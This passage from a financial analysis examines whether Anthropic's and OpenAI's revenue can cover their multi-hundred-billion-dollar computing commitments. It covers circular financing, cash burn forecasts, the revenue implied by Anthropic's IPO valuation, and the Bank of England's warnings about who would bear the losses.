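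The gap is smaller than this suggests. The $150 billion leaves out Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's own AI products, and businesses that rent chips to run open-weight models. AI also brings in money that companies don't label as AI revenue, for example by choosing better advertisements. Even so, revenue from customers would have to more than double to repay this year's investment alone.

### The case that revenue will catch up

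Optimists point out that AI revenue has grown this quickly before. Blake cites figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures showing that businesses spent $11.5 billion on generative AI in 2024 and $37 billion in 2025. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 10% a quarter until early 2029 to rise from $80 billion to $200 billion. It grew 47% in the third quarter, though the company's critics describe that as a slowdown.

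Margins on serving customers also help repay the capital. Using the earlier figures, a megawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $11 million a year, including a 10% return over five years. Anthropic earns more than $60 million on each megawatt that serves paying customers, so that capacity repays its cost several times over. But most of Anthropic's computing goes to research and other work that doesn't bring in revenue directly.

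In the SemiAnalysis discussion that 许 describes, Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros compared Anthropic's ratio of commitments to annualized revenue with OpenAI's a year earlier. OpenAI's was 70 to 1, with $1.4 trillion of commitments and $20 billion of revenue. He put Anthropic's at about 6 to 1, based on $500 billion of commitments, but the latest total makes it 11 to 1. Counting only commitments due by the end of 2030, the ratio is about 6 to 1 for Anthropic and 13 to 1 for OpenAI.

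An AI company with too much capacity could also rent it to someone else. SpaceX already does this by renting Anthropic data centres that xAI built for its own models. Short-term computing is so expensive at the moment that Anthropic could probably resell any spare capacity for more than it pays, if its contracts allow that. But it would only want to resell if demand for Claude fell, and if demand for AI were falling generally, other companies would be trying to sell capacity too.

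Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its purchases around a pessimistic forecast, near the tenth percentile of the growth it considers possible, according to EconoTimes. The company's cash makes this plausible. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Sean, and its stock-market listing raised about $81 billion more. The next table assumes that Anthropic signs no new contracts, cancels nothing, and keeps its other cash costs at the third quarter's level of roughly $18 billion a year until the end of 2030:

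| Average annual revenue | Total revenue | Computing commitments | Other cash costs | Cash left at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $255 billion | −$452 billion | −$78 billion | −$62 billion |
| $80 billion | $340 billion | −$452 billion | −$78 billion | $23 billion |
| $100 billion | $425 billion | −$452 billion | −$78 billion | $108 billion |

Anthropic could therefore pay its bills until 2031 even if its revenue never grew again. But its investors would have received no return, and it would still have $449 billion of commitments to meet. If revenue fell by a quarter, the company would run out of cash unless it cancelled the SpaceX contract or raised more money.

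### The case that it won't

Pessimists stress that AI companies have fixed bills but uncertain revenue. Anthropic's customers have committed to purchases worth only about 1.5% of what the company has committed to spend. According to Kahn, Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering businesses cheaper tokens in return for multi-year contracts with minimum spending. These contracts make revenue safer but lower the price per token.

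Anthropic tells investors that it expects its growth rate to fall. About a fifth of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from two customers, and a customer of that size can reduce revenue by billions of dollars if it cuts its spending. Parekh writes that Microsoft and Meta, both large customers, have already cut their spending on Claude.

Another worry is circular financing, in which a supplier gives a customer the money to buy the supplier's products. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to InterCapital. AMD is buying up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and supplying it with more than $20 billion of computing. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is. If Amazon invests $25 billion and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's cloud,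 Amazon reports $25 billion of revenue even though no outside customer has bought anything.

Circular financing seems to account for a modest part of Anthropic's demand. Amazon's total investment equals 30% of Anthropic's commitment to Amazon, and Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, so customers were paying the computing bills. Circular financing matters more for OpenAI, which can't pay its suppliers without investors' money.

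### OpenAI's cash forecasts

OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information summarised in *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026* (Pritchard, 2026). It used $8.5 billion in 2025. In June it had forecast $25 billion for 2026 and $57 billion for 2027, so the two-year total has risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion, but more of the spending now falls in 2026. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the spending sped up in the second half of the year.

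OpenAI expects to burn through $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. The figure comes from a presentation that the Financial Times obtained, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify it (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*). If the total still holds, about $193 billion of it falls in 2028 to 2030, so OpenAI doesn't expect its heavy losses to end soon.

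Sina's *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (2026) reports a revenue target of $350 billion alongside the projected cash burn of more than $278 billion. The target is probably for 2030 alone, because if OpenAI spends $856 billion on computing over the five years and uses only $278 billion of cash, its revenue over the period has to be at least $578 billion. To reach $350 billion in 2030, OpenAI would have to multiply October's annualized revenue by seven in about four years.

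OpenAI had more than $73 billion of cash and securities at the end of March. By its own forecast, it will have about $32 billion left at the end of this year, which wouldn't last through 2027. It was looking for new investors in September and plans to list its shares in 2027. Its ability to meet its commitments therefore depends at least as much on investors' confidence as on its customers.

### What a $1.5 trillion Anthropic assumes

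Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which implies a value of about $1.75 trillion. The research firm Morningstar thought they were worth $92 each.

At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, investors paid about 19 times Anthropic's annualized revenue. In May the multiple was 20.5, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), when the company was valued at $965 billion on revenue of $47 billion. Because the multiple has fallen slightly, the rise in Anthropic's value since May comes entirely from higher revenue.

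A rough calculation shows what would justify the price. An investor who wants 10% a year needs the company to be worth about $2.4 trillion in five years. If investors then pay 25 times yearly profit after tax, a fairly generous price for a large company, Anthropic needs $97 billion of profit, or about $121 billion before tax at a 20% rate:

| Operating margin in 2031 | Revenue needed | Growth per year from $80 billion |
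|---|---|---|
| 20% | $604 billion | 50% |
| 30% | $403 billion | 38% |
| 40% | $302 billion | 30% |

For comparison, Alphabet, Google's parent company, has revenue running at about $510 billion a year and an operating margin of 32%. To justify its listing price, in five years Anthropic would need almost as much revenue as Alphabet has today, with a similar margin. It would need even more if it issued new shares to pay for computing. Even without new shares, the required revenue is about twice the roughly $200 billion Anthropic needs to pay for its commitments, so the company could meet every contract and still disappoint its shareholders.

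### Who bears the loss if revenue falls short

Shareholders of the AI companies would lose first. Anthropic would spend the money it raised in its listing on capacity it didn't need, and its share price would probably fall long before the cash ran out. OpenAI's investors would have to put in more money or accept a much lower value for their shares.

A contract that Anthropic can't cancel protects its suppliers only as long as Anthropic can pay. If it couldn't, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to negotiate, and they would lose both as suppliers and as part-owners of Anthropic. Anthropic's commitment is about 19% of the $578 billion in future sales that Amazon's cloud business has under contract. The large cloud companies could rent the capacity to others at a lower price, and their other profits would probably cover the loss.

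Smaller companies and their lenders are more exposed. Eliahou Ontiveros said that developers couldn't finance a data centre on Anthropic's credit alone before the listing, so stronger companies have often had to guarantee the debt. For example, one company exists only to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged its financing, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Cape Fear Advisors puts the debt at about $35 billion, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips had lost most of their value, Broadcom would take most of the loss and lenders without a guarantee would take the rest. Some developers have also accepted risks. Cipher, a former bitcoin miner, agreed to cover the first $359 million of cost overruns at a site in Texas for Anthropic's partner Fluidstack.

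Losses could also spread to investors who have never bought an AI company's shares. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to reach others. The Bank expects the large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It estimates that their debts and other commitments, including leases, purchase contracts and guarantees, total just over $4 trillion (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). That total covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026).

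The $4 trillion is the amount these companies might have to pay, not a forecast of losses, and much of it would be due over many years. The Bank is concerned that outsiders can't see who would end up paying. A cloud company may finance a project, supply it with equipment and rent its capacity, while a separate company holds the debt.

Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England thinks these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in November, when companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week before partly recovering, with limited effects on other markets. The gap in borrowing costs between lower-rated borrowers linked to AI and safer companies has already widened. These lower-rated borrowers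 would have the most trouble replacing their loans if an AI company stopped paying rent.
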